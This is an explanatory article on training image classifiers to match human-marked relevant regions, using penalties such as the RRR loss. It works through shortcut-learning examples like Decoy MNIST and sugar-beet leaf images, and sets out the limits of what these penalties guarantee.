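# Training vision models to match human explanations as well as labels, and whether this improves accuracy

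## How a human explanation becomes part of training

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Developers normally train it on labels alone, by showing it many pictures tagged with the correct class and adjusting it until its answers match the tags. A family of methods known as explanation-guided learning, or model guidance, adds a second kind of supervision. People mark the parts of each picture that they consider relevant to the label, and training penalises the network for using other parts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) set the form that much later work has followed. The hope is that the classifier will reach its answers on sensible grounds and therefore make fewer mistakes on new pictures, but experiments are needed to tell whether better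 grounds do improve accuracy.

The idea predates the current generation of networks. In 2007 Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko used "annotator rationales" to improve text categorisation. Annotators labelled each document and also marked the passages that justified the label. Jeff Donahue and Kristen Grauman applied such rationales to visual recognition in 2011. Ross and colleagues considered this earlier work either specific to one domain or lacking a full loop, in which a model produces an explanation and training then corrects it.

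### What the labels leave open

A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start at arbitrary values. For each batch of pictures, training computes a label loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. Backpropagation then computes the derivative of this loss with respect to every weight, and training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss doesn't depend on which part of the picture the network used as evidence. If one network responds to the cow in a picture of a cow on grass and another responds to the grass, but both give "cow" a probability of 0.9, their losses are equal.

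*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably outside it. A simple fully connected network was trained to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It could have used at least three features to do this, including shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and location. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to guessing when the shapes were moved elsewhere. Test pictures with the same arrangement as the training pictures cannot reveal such a shortcut. The paper also describes a real pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token on the scan. Combining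 this with each hospital's pneumonia rate let it predict pneumonia reasonably well, but not on scans from new hospitals.

Some alternative rules are reasonable. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan trained three copies of a network to detect smiles, and all three reached 92–93% accuracy. In one copy, the most influential point was on the mouth in 84% of pictures. In another, it was on the mouth in 0.2% and on the nose in 54%. The third copy relied on both. People can also recognise a smile from several parts of the face, so it is hard to call any of these rules a mistake, but someone deploying the system where people wear masks would want to know which copy they had.

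Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, point out that many solutions minimise a task loss equally well while relying on different concepts. A specification is an extra requirement that selects among these solutions. A human marking of relevant regions can serve as a specification if the network contains something to compare it with.

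### Attribution maps

The model's explanation is an attribution map, a heat map that scores each image location by how much it influenced the model's output. There are many ways to compute one, but for training the map must be differentiable so that its gradient can be used to update the model's weights.

The simplest method is the input gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used to produce a "class saliency map". For a class score $f$ and a pixel $x_i$, the gradient is $\partial f/\partial x_i$, or how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Ross and colleagues favoured it because it is quick to compute and is perpendicular to the model's decision boundary, so it directly describes what would change the answer. They also acknowledged that far from the boundary, where the model is confident, the gradient can be close to zero even at pixels that matter.

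Convolutional networks, the long-standing standard for images, slide small filters over the picture and build up layers of feature maps, each recording where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works on the last of these layers. It takes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of feature map $A^k$ and averages over the $Z$ cells to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive part:

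$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad H^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result $H^c$ is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, but it is specific to a class, so in a picture with a cat and a dog, the cat map covers the cat. Computing it takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. An earlier technique, CAM, does the same for networks in which the averaged feature maps feed directly into the class scores, using the weights that connect the maps to the scores.

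Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deal with the vanishing gradient of a confident model. The method starts from an uninformative baseline $x'$, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real picture $x$, and accumulates the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

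The scores of all pixels then add up exactly to the difference between the model's output for the picture and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over many gradients approximates the integral. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) judged that this took too much computation during training, so in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* they switched to a special network design for which one backward pass gives the exact answer.

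Vision transformers, a newer kind of network, cut the picture into patches and let each patch take in information from the others in proportions called attention weights. These weights can be used to build an attribution map. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) found that raw attention weights track gradient-based importance less well than attention rollout, which combines the weights from all layers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes the calculation: average each layer's attention matrix over its parallel heads, mix the result in equal parts with the identity matrix (because each patch also carries its own content forward), and multiply the matrices of all layers together. Rollout gives the same map for a picture whatever the class, which is a problem if the human marked one object among several. *Transformer Interpretability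 Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) made the map depend on the class again by including relevance scores and gradients in the combination.

Any score that compares maps depends a good deal on the method used to compute them. Bang and colleagues measured the overlap between human boxes and the maps of ImageNet classifiers, and found scores from 0 to 0.2 with input gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. An overlap of 0.2 is therefore high for input gradients but low for Grad-CAM.

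### Human importance maps and what they cost

The human side of the comparison is a human importance map, which is any human marking of relevant image regions. A bounding box is a rectangle around the object, while a segmentation mask follows its outline. Rao and colleagues chose boxes over masks because boxes take much less work to obtain. Some maps require no new annotation because they can be taken from existing data. Bang and colleagues reused the boxes that come with ImageNet, derived a mouth region from the facial landmarks in a set of celebrity portraits, and made masks for handwritten digits by selecting the bright pixels. Painted click maps, such as those from the online game ClickMe, need many willing participants. Gaze heat maps need an eye tracker and someone to look at every picture, but no drawing.

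Maps that are cheap to collect may also be imprecise. A rectangle around a cyclist includes a lot of road. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) points out that an expert's box on a chest X-ray can include healthy tissue along with the disease. Boxes and masks also record where the object is rather than what people use to recognise it.

The human effort required also depends on how many images need marking. Ross and colleagues tested this on artificial images of 5 by 5 pixels, in which two rules predicted the class equally well: whether the four corners had the same colour, and whether the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Without marked examples, the network learned the corner rule on every restart. Penalising its use of the corners made it switch to the other rule, but this took about a thousand marked examples,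 or 5% of the data. When every training batch contained marked examples, 50 were enough. That figure can't safely be applied to photographs, but it suggests that marking only some of the images can be enough.

### One loss with two terms

The two kinds of supervision meet in a single quantity to minimise:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{explanation}}$$

The second term is the explanation penalty, which grows as the attribution map departs from the human importance map. The penalty weight λ sets how much this term counts. Developers usually tune such weights on held-out pictures, but if those pictures contain the same shortcut as the training set, a model that keeps using the shortcut scores best. Ross and colleagues instead advise raising λ until both terms are of similar size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger λ made the label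 term negligible, and the model's predictions were no better than guesses.

Penalties fall into two broad families. One suppresses attribution outside the marked region and leaves the inside alone. With $M_i=1$ for a location inside the region, $M_i=0$ outside, and $A_i$ for the attribution there, a typical version is

$$L_{\text{explanation}}=\sum_i (1-M_i)\,A_i^2$$

The RRR loss of Ross and colleagues is of this type and uses input gradients as the attributions. They considered enlarging the gradients inside the region instead, but decided against it because gradients at relevant pixels should be small when the model is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

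The other family matches the whole map, for instance by minimising the average of $|M_i-\hat A_i|$, where $\hat A_i$ is the positive attribution scaled to a maximum of 1. This also lowers attribution outside the region, but it rewards the network for filling the region evenly. That may be harmless with a tight mask, but with a box it encourages attribution on any background inside the box. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), a study of medical images, rejects the requirement to fill the box because it would teach the model to spread its evidence over healthy tissue. The study instead penalises the share of strong attribution that falls outside the box, so a small bright spot on the lesion incurs no penalty. Rao and colleagues' "Energy" loss is a similar compromise, which maximises the fraction of positive attribution inside the box regardless of how it is distributed there.

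Neither family has to use gradients. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025), which trains control policies from camera images, penalises the squared activity of the network's feature maps wherever a relevance map is low. This takes less computation than using gradients, but strong activity in a region shows only that the network has detected something there, and later layers may not use it.

### The derivative of a derivative

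A gradient-based map complicates training because the penalty contains the derivative of the output with respect to the pixels. Reducing the penalty means differentiating it with respect to the weights, which requires a second derivative, taken once by pixel and once by weight. In the simplest case, the score is $wx$, with one weight and one pixel. Its derivative by the pixel is $w$, the penalty is $w^2$, and the derivative of the penalty by the weight is $2w$, so each step shrinks $w$.

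In deep networks, this procedure is called double backpropagation. Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun described it for a small network in 1992. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) explains it by unrolling the computation. The forward pass yields the output, and the backward pass yields the input gradient. The two passes, joined end to end, form the forward pass of a network twice as deep, and ordinary backpropagation through this longer network gives the derivatives that training needs. This avoids computing the full table of second derivatives, which would be infeasible for millions of weights.

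A gradient penalty adds computation to training. Etmann counts the computationally heavy steps, in which a layer's weights act on its input or on a gradient passing back. A network of $N$ layers needs $2N-1$ of these steps without a penalty and $5N-2$ with a general gradient penalty. If the penalty applies to the gradient of the label loss itself, some values can be reused, which reduces the count to $4N-1$. For 50 layers, that is 99 steps without a penalty, 248 with a general one and 199 with reuse, so a penalty makes training take about two to two and a half times as much computation. Images with several labelled objects would multiply the computation further, which Rao and colleagues avoided by picking one class per image at random in each batch.

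The penalty also gives a training signal in networks with ReLU units, which most image networks use. A ReLU passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The penalty can still train the network because the slope of the score depends on the weights. In the case of $wx$, the score is a straight line in the pixel $x$, but its slope is the weight $w$. Etmann shows that the same holds in a deep ReLU network. The penalty jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, but averaging over a batch of pictures smooths out most of this.

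### Two cues, worked through

This example uses a model with two inputs to show what the penalty can do, and all its figures are illustrative arithmetic. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. The object cue $x_1$ and the background cue $x_2$ also take these values, and both equal the label in every training picture. The model computes the score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and predicts the label from the score's sign. Its label loss is $\log(1+e^{-y\cdot\text{score}})$.

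Weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) both give a score of 2 in the direction of the correct label. Both therefore have a label loss of 0.127, and more training pictures of this kind will not separate them. But when training starts from (0, 0), the model ends up using both cues equally, because the cues never differ and so both weights receive the same update at every step. The usual penalty on large weights reinforces this, since the squares add up to 2 for (1, 1) and to 4 for (2, 0).

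Suppose a person marks the object as relevant and the background as irrelevant. The input gradient of the score is $(w_1, w_2)$, so a penalty on the gradient outside the marked region is $\lambda w_2^2$. It adds λ to the loss of (1, 1) and nothing to that of (2, 0). With λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.227 and 0.127, so the penalty breaks the tie in favor of (2, 0) without raising the label loss. If the background is flipped at test time, so that $x_2=-y$, the model with weights (2, 0) still classifies every picture correctly, while the model with weights (1, 1) gives every picture a score of 0, which favors neither class.

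This example favors the penalty because the background added no information beyond what the object supplied. Suppose instead that the object cue is right in 80% of pictures and the background cue in 90%, independently of each other given the label. When the cues disagree, the background is more likely to be right, so the most accurate rule always follows the background and scores 90%. A penalty strong enough to remove the background leaves only the object cue, which scores 80%. The effect on test accuracy depends on how reliable the background is in the test pictures.

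| Background cue right at test | Accuracy when following the background | Accuracy when ignoring it | Effect of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in training | 90% | 80% | −10 points |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | none |
| 50%, pure chance | 50% | 80% | +30 points |

The human marking is equally correct in every row, but whether it helps depends on something about the test data that the marking does not include. A fall in in-distribution accuracy (accuracy on test images drawn in the same way as the training images) can mean that the penalty worked as intended.

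A penalty can also lower accuracy by forcing the network to learn a harder rule. In the 5-by-5 images of Ross and colleagues, a network could classify by whether the four corners matched or by whether three pixels in the top row all had different colours. Penalising everything except the corners let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. Penalising the corners forced it to use the top-row rule, and its accuracy was lower than the unpenalised network's until the training set was large enough. The top-row rule may need more examples because three pixels can take different colours in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only 4.

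### Did the map move, the rule, or the accuracy?

In the two-cue model, the attribution map consists of the weights, so changing the map also changes the decision rule. In a deep network, the map may change without the decision rule changing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reaches its output. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because people will trust it. An explanation penalty trains directly for plausibility. Ross and colleagues acknowledged the further assumption that explanations describe the model's behaviour faithfully, in which case constraining the explanations should constrain the behaviour.

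Any experiment in this field should therefore report whether training changed the model's attribution map, its decision rule and its accuracy. A change in the map is easy to check by measuring how much attribution falls inside the human region. Checking the decision rule requires altering the pictures, for example by removing the object or swapping the background, and recording the model's answers. Whether accuracy changes depends on the test pictures, as the table shows. Researchers can't infer any one of these results from another. Across 195 ImageNet classifiers, Bang and colleagues found accurate models whose maps agreed poorly with human boxes and inaccurate ones whose maps agreed well.

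In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) measured models' attribution, their accuracy and what they relied on to classify pictures. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added a cue, which was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The cue agreed with the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of training pictures, but only at chance in the test pictures. Penalties on the input gradient raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, whether they suppressed attribution outside the garment or matched the whole attribution map to it. Average accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points, which probably overstates the gain because they chose the penalty weight λ by accuracy on the same test pictures. They also tested the models on pictures with only the garment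 and pictures with only the cue, to see which the models relied on. The gradient penalties shifted reliance towards the garment in some settings, but not consistently.

Cutting out the garment with the same masks and adding the cut-outs to the training pictures raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. It also shifted the model's reliance more dependably than the gradient penalties did, at least where the cue could be cut away, which is impossible for a tint over the whole image. The human markings therefore held useful information, only part of which the penalties passed on to the model. Accuracy gains on pictures where the cue was no better than chance often came with losses on pictures where it still worked, as expected from the two-cue arithmetic.

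In one case studied by Dembinsky and colleagues, the coloured square indicated the correct label 95% of the time. Combining all their training objectives improved accuracy without the cue, reduced the model's reliance on the square and moved the map onto the garment. However, the new map scored worse than the original on a test of faithfulness, which alters the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how strongly the output changes. The original map had correctly shown that the model used the square. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that training had changed the map more than it had changed the model itself.

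## Penalising reliance on a planted shortcut in Decoy MNIST

Ross and colleagues used a similar shortcut in 2017, before Dembinsky and colleagues pasted a coloured square into their pictures. They added a grey square to pictures of handwritten digits, and its shade indicated the correct digit. Penalising the model for relying on the square's pixels restored the accuracy it had lost because of the square.

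### The RRR loss term by term

For a set of pictures $n$ with pixels $d$ and classes $k$, the full RRR loss is

$$L=-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda\sum_{n,d}\Big((1-M_{nd})\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\beta\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives class $k$. The middle term is the explanation penalty, where $M_{nd}=0$ at the pixels a person has marked as irrelevant. The last term is the usual penalty on large weights $\theta_i$.

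The penalty uses the gradient of the log-probabilities, summed over all classes. Ross and colleagues chose the log-probabilities because they performed best in practice, and a short calculation suggests why. If $z_j$ is the network's score for class $j$ before conversion to probabilities, and there are $K$ classes, the derivative of the sum with respect to $z_j$ is $1-K\hat y_j$. When a ten-class network assigns nearly all the probability to one class, this derivative is about −9 for that class and +1 for each of the others, so an irrelevant pixel that moves the scores still adds to the loss. The gradient of the probability itself would be close to zero here, and the network could keep using a shortcut with almost no penalty.

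The loss doesn't reward large gradients at relevant pixels, because a confident network should have small gradients there. For example, making one stroke of a clear 7 slightly brighter shouldn't change the network's answer.

Ross and colleagues chose to penalise reliance on the marked pixels rather than delete them, because annotators can mark the wrong pixels, and a network can still use a penalised pixel if doing so lowers the label loss enough. The masks can also differ between pictures, and a picture without a mask adds nothing to the penalty.

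### Grey swatches that give away the digit

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 by 28 pixels. To make Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues added a 4 by 4 pixel grey swatch to a random corner of each picture. In the training pictures, the swatch's shade is 255 − 25y for the digit y, so a 0 has a white swatch (255) and a 9 has a dark grey one (30). In the test pictures, the shade is random.

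The network was small, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. On plain MNIST it reached 98% training accuracy and 96% test accuracy. With the swatches, training accuracy rose to 99.6% and test accuracy fell to 55%. The network classified one 7 as a 3, and the input gradient highlighted the swatch. Penalising the gradient on the swatches during training brought test accuracy back to the plain-MNIST level.

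The test pictures break the link between shade and digit, so accuracy on them is also a check on whether a network still goes by the shade. Even the unpenalised network did much better than the 10% expected from guessing. Ross and colleagues put this down to the swatch rule not being especially simple and the digits not being especially complex.

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with a small convolutional network. The swatches lowered its test accuracy from 98.8% to 78.9%, and the RRR loss restored it to 98.8%. On a version with pictures of clothing, the RRR loss raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%, compared with 89.1% for a network trained without swatches. A few dozen masks were enough to overcome the effect of the swatches, and on the digits, masks that covered only half of each swatch worked almost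 as well as complete ones.

As a control, they also used meaningless masks, which marked a small rectangle at the middle of the top or bottom edge, where there was neither swatch nor digit. The RRR loss gained 3.3 points on the digits with these masks, well within the variation between runs, and 19.9 points with correct masks, so its gain came from what the masks marked. They ran the same control on a different penalty, from *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019), which splits each class score into a part due to the marked pixels and a remainder. This penalty gained 17.8 points with meaningless masks and 18.2 with correct ones, so most of its improvement had little to do with where people said the shortcut was.

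Results differed between attribution methods. Friedrich and colleagues measured the share of the swatch area with attribution above a threshold. After RRR training on the digits, this share fell from 23.1% to 0.0% with input gradients, which the loss penalises, but only from 38.7% to 13.3% with Grad-CAM. With LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's answers on altered copies of the picture, it fell from 59.8% to 32.1%. Yet accuracy had returned to the swatch-free level, so either the Grad-CAM and LIME maps were partly inaccurate, or the network's remaining reliance on the swatch was too weak to change many answers.

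Reliance on a larger decoy is harder to remove. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) filled half of each picture with a decoy and swapped the two halves at random. Training on labels alone gave 15.1% accuracy, and the gradient penalty raised this to 72.5%, with 46.2% on the worst digit. They argue that the penalty controls the network only very close to the training pictures. Accuracy reached 96.9% when they also trained the network on copies with the decoy pixels altered in the most damaging way.

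### Setting λ when the validation pictures share the shortcut

Validation images held out from the Decoy MNIST training data have the same informative swatches, so Ross and colleagues chose λ to make the two loss terms similar in size. This gave a λ of 1000 in most experiments. When they compared a range of values, test accuracy was highest when the two terms started out at similar sizes.

The figure of 1000 doesn't carry over to other set-ups. Input gradients depend on the scale of the pixels. If the same network receives values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, with its first-layer weights adjusted to match, its gradients are 255 times smaller and the squared penalty is about 65,000 times smaller. Using the same type of network for both, Friedrich and colleagues set λ to 10 for digits and 100 for clothing. They picked these values by accuracy on the test pictures with random swatches, which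 makes their results somewhat optimistic and isn't possible for someone facing an unknown shortcut, who has no such pictures.

In Ross and colleagues' experiments, the network guessed when λ was far too large because a network that gives every digit a probability of 10%, whatever the picture, has no input gradient and therefore no explanation penalty. The label loss was negligible by comparison, so it didn't pull the network away from that solution. The timing of the penalty also matters. When Friedrich and colleagues switched on the RRR loss in a network that had already trained on the swatches for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), the penalty rose sharply and accuracy dropped before it recovered.

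### Choosing between rules, with and without annotation

The 5-by-5 colour images of Ross and colleagues show in more detail how a mask changes the rule the network uses. The network switched gradually from the corner rule to the top-row rule, using a mixture of the two over a wide range of λ and of the number of marked images.

The effect on accuracy also depended on which pixels the mask penalised. Penalising only the corners lowered accuracy on small training sets, while penalising everything except the three top-row pixels consistently improved it. Both masks favoured the harder top-row rule, so the rule's difficulty alone does not explain the loss. The second mask probably helped because it also excluded the 18 pixels that carry no information about the class, which left the network far less to search through.

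Nobody can draw a mask for a shortcut they haven't noticed. For this case, Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called find-another-explanation:

1. Train a network on labels alone.
2. Compute its input gradients on all training pictures and mark the pixels with the largest ones, for instance those with at least 67% of the maximum.
3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked pixels.
4. Add the new network's own strongest pixels to the mask and repeat, until accuracy falls or the maps stop changing.

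On the colour images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third used neither rule, and it had noisy maps and low accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, one round of penalties restored accuracy to the plain-MNIST level, although by the last round some maps highlighted the swatches again.

The procedure produces candidate networks, and a person still has to choose among them. It penalises whatever features the first network used, whether or not they were the right ones. If that network had relied on the digits, the next round would have pushed the new network towards the swatches.

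### A shortcut nobody planted

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) found a shortcut in data from plant disease research. The images showed small discs cut from sugar beet leaves, 504 from healthy plants and 1,906 from plants infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The hyperspectral camera recorded many narrow bands of light, including some beyond the visible range. A convolutional network distinguished healthy from infected leaves with 99% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), which seemed too high for such a difficult task.

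Grad-CAM maps suggested that the network used the leaf tissue for healthy leaves but the agar, the nutrient gel under the leaf discs, for infected ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the gel's reflectance differed between healthy and infected samples, so the shortcut was real. An ordinary test set could not have exposed it because the test discs lay on the same gel.

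A plant physiologist judged from the maps that the background was always a wrong reason. Schramowski and colleagues therefore made a mask marking the background of each picture and retrained the network from its original starting weights. They moved the RRR penalty from the input pixels to the last convolutional layer, where it penalised the gradient of the log-probabilities with respect to the feature maps at every location outside the leaf. Grad-CAM computes its weights from these gradients. A related version that penalises the Grad-CAM map itself is also faster to train with than the original. When Friedrich and colleagues tested it on Decoy MNIST, training took 96 seconds without a penalty, 291 with the Grad-CAM penalty and 492 with the input-gradient penalty.

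Schramowski and colleagues had no pictures of leaves without the gel, so they replaced the background of the test pictures with a uniform value. They tried the average of the training backgrounds and the average of the whole training pictures.

| Background of the test pictures | Labels only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole pictures | 50% | 82% |

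After retraining, the maps highlighted the leaf and often the spots themselves, but this alone is weak evidence because Schramowski and colleagues chose λ by looking at the maps. Replacing the backgrounds is a better check, and it shows that the network relied less on the gel than before. It is hard to say how much less, because retraining raised accuracy by 6 points with one replacement and 32 with the other. The retrained network still lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed, either because it may have kept some reliance on the gel or because the artificial backgrounds may have disturbed it. Its accuracy on unchanged pictures fell from 99% to 95%, as expected when a network relies less on a cue that worked there.

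The penalty worked less well on ordinary colour pictures made from the same recordings. Schramowski and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1000, and none gave acceptable maps in all five training runs. Balanced accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and the network still made some decisions from the background. Their explanation is that the hyperspectral network could switch from the background to light outside the visible range to recognise infected tissue, and the colour pictures don't contain that light.

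Heo and colleagues later returned to the plant data with a different network and the input-gradient penalty, again replacing the test backgrounds with an average value. Average accuracy over the two classes rose only from 71.3% to 72.4%, but accuracy on the worse class rose from 54.8% to 68.2%. Training on altered backgrounds achieved 79.8% and 78.5%, respectively. As with the garment cut-outs of Dembinsky and colleagues, the masks helped more when used to alter the images.

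Schramowski and colleagues intended the plant study as an example of explanatory interactive learning, a general loop in which the network shows a person its prediction and its map for a chosen picture. If the prediction is right but the map highlights something irrelevant, the person marks that area. The mark is then used either to define a penalty or to make counterexamples, which are copies of the picture with the same label and random values in the marked area. On clothing pictures with decoy swatches, accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per picture and 85% with three. The RRR loss also reached 85%. Simulated users gave these corrections, and the plant physiologist in effect gave one instruction for the whole data set, so neither experiment tested a long exchange between a person and a network.

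In a survey, 106 participants watched a simulated classifier improve to perfect accuracy. Those shown explanations that ended up highlighting the wrong pixels trusted the classifier less than those who saw correct explanations or none. An explanation that looks right but misrepresents how the classifier decides could therefore restore trust that the classifier doesn't deserve.

### What planted shortcuts leave untested

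Planted shortcuts remain a common test. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) adds Decoy DERM, which puts coloured patches in the corners of skin pictures, and *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) uses Decoy MNIST with guidance from a vision-language model. Success on such tests shows that a penalty can remove a known shortcut, but not that it improves a classifier on ordinary pictures, because the swatches in the test set are random and ignoring them is guaranteed to help. The digit alone is also enough to classify the picture, so the network loses no information it needs by ignoring the swatch.

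Penalising the shortcut worked less well on skin-cancer pictures from a public archive. About half of the benign lesions in this archive have a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancers do. Rieger and colleagues penalised reliance on the patches with the RRR loss and tested on pictures without patches. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a random cancer gets a higher cancer score than a random benign lesion, fell from 0.87 to 0.75. Memory limits kept them from trying many settings, so poor tuning may explain part of the drop. But Friedrich and colleagues found no gain either. Accuracy on patch-free pictures was 88.4% both without a penalty and with the Grad-CAM version, even though the share of the patch area highlighted by Grad-CAM fell from 35.2% to 0.9%.

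An average accuracy can also hide an increase in dangerous errors. When Heo and colleagues applied the gradient penalty to these pictures, accuracy on benign lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, while accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. The network was more likely to label any lesion benign, and mistaking a cancer for a benign lesion is more dangerous for a patient than the reverse.

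The results may have been disappointing partly because the patches weren't the only shortcut. After penalising reliance on the patches, Friedrich and colleagues saw attribution in the dark corners of some skin pictures. Nobody had marked those corners, so the network could still use them without penalty.

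## What an explanation penalty can and cannot guarantee

Even if someone had marked the dark corners of the skin pictures, the networks might still have used them. Explanation penalties assume that constraining a network's explanations also constrains its behaviour, as Ross and colleagues acknowledged. This assumption may fail because an explanation map may describe the network's behaviour only very close to each training picture, and because training can change the map while the network keeps using the same evidence.

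### Explanations as limits on the choice of model

*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) treats an explanation as a restriction on the models that training may choose from. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of models an architecture can express. For a model $h$ and a picture $x$, the loss $\phi(h,x)$ is zero if a person would accept the model's explanation, and otherwise measures how far the explanation is from acceptable. The models whose average $\phi$ on new pictures is at most $\tau$ form a smaller set, $\mathcal H_{\phi,\tau}$. Training then picks the model that makes the fewest errors on the labelled pictures while keeping $\phi$ low on the explained ones.

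A smaller set helps because a large one contains many models that fit a few labelled pictures by luck. Rademacher complexity, $R_n$, measures this risk. It is the average degree to which the best-fitting model in the set can match random labels on $n$ pictures. If explained pictures are unlimited, the model $h$ that training picks satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{err}(h)\le \mathrm{err}(h^*_\tau)+2R_n(\mathcal H_{\phi,\tau})+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

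where $h^*_\tau$ is the most accurate model in the restricted set. With a finite number of explained pictures, the limit $\tau$ becomes slightly uncertain. The standard bound without explanations has the error of the best model overall as its first term and the larger $R_n(\mathcal H)$ as its second.

The explanation therefore lowers the second term but may raise the first. If the best model overall satisfies the constraint, the first term stays the same and the explanation tightens the bound. Pukdee and colleagues don't require the best model to satisfy the constraint, but they warn that a constraint it violates may exclude every good model. In the two-cue example, ignoring the more reliable background raised the lowest achievable error from 10% to 20%, and more labelled pictures would not lower it. The benefit, however, shrinks as labelled pictures are added, because $R_n$ falls towards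 zero with or without the constraint.

For linear models, Pukdee and colleagues calculate how much the set shrinks. The model's score is $\langle w,x\rangle$, the weights $w$ have length at most $B$, and the inputs are spread evenly over a unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. The explanation gives the direction of a reference gradient $w'$, and the constraint admits only weights within an angle $\tau$ of it. Then

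$$R_n(\mathcal H_{\phi,\tau})\le\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\Big(p\sin\tau+\frac{1-p}{2}\Big),\qquad p=\mathrm{erf}\Big(\frac{\sqrt d\,\sin\tau}{\sqrt2}\Big)$$

The usual bound is $B/\sqrt n$, and the factor in brackets reduces it. The error function, erf, approaches 1 in high dimensions, so the factor is about $\sin\tau$. With 1,000 dimensions and an angle $\tau$ of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the factor is 0.10, and the complexity term reaches a given value with about a hundredth of the labelled examples. This reduction has no drawback only if the best model's weights also lie within that angle of $w'$.

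One explained picture is enough to determine a linear model's gradient, which is the same everywhere, but a network's gradient changes from picture to picture. Pukdee and colleagues also prove a bound for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, but it requires the gradient to stay close to the reference almost everywhere in the input space, and an explanation penalty applies only to the training pictures. In their experiments with such networks, a plain penalty similar to the RRR loss, applied at 20 explained points, did not keep the gradients close to the reference on new data. The gradients were closer when training alternated between fitting the labels and imitating, on 1,000 unlabelled points, a model that satisfied the constraint.

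The theory also assumes that the test pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures. It shows how a correct explanation can replace some labels, but it doesn't cover Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut in the training pictures fails on the test pictures.

### Flat at the training pictures, steep between them

A small example shows why a zero gradient at the training pictures isn't enough. Let $x$ be the brightness of the background, which is 0 in every training picture of a horse and 1 in every picture of a cow. Consider a network that answers "cow" whenever

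$$f(x)=x-\frac{\sin(2\pi x)}{2\pi}$$

is above 0.5. The slope of this function is $1-\cos(2\pi x)$, which is exactly zero at $x=0$ and at $x=1$, so the explanation penalty is zero on every training picture. Yet $f(0)=0$ and $f(1)=1$, so the network decides entirely by the background. It gives the same answers as the straight line $f(x)=x$, whose slope of 1 would incur the full penalty. All the change happens between the training points, where the slope reaches 2 and the penalty never measures it.

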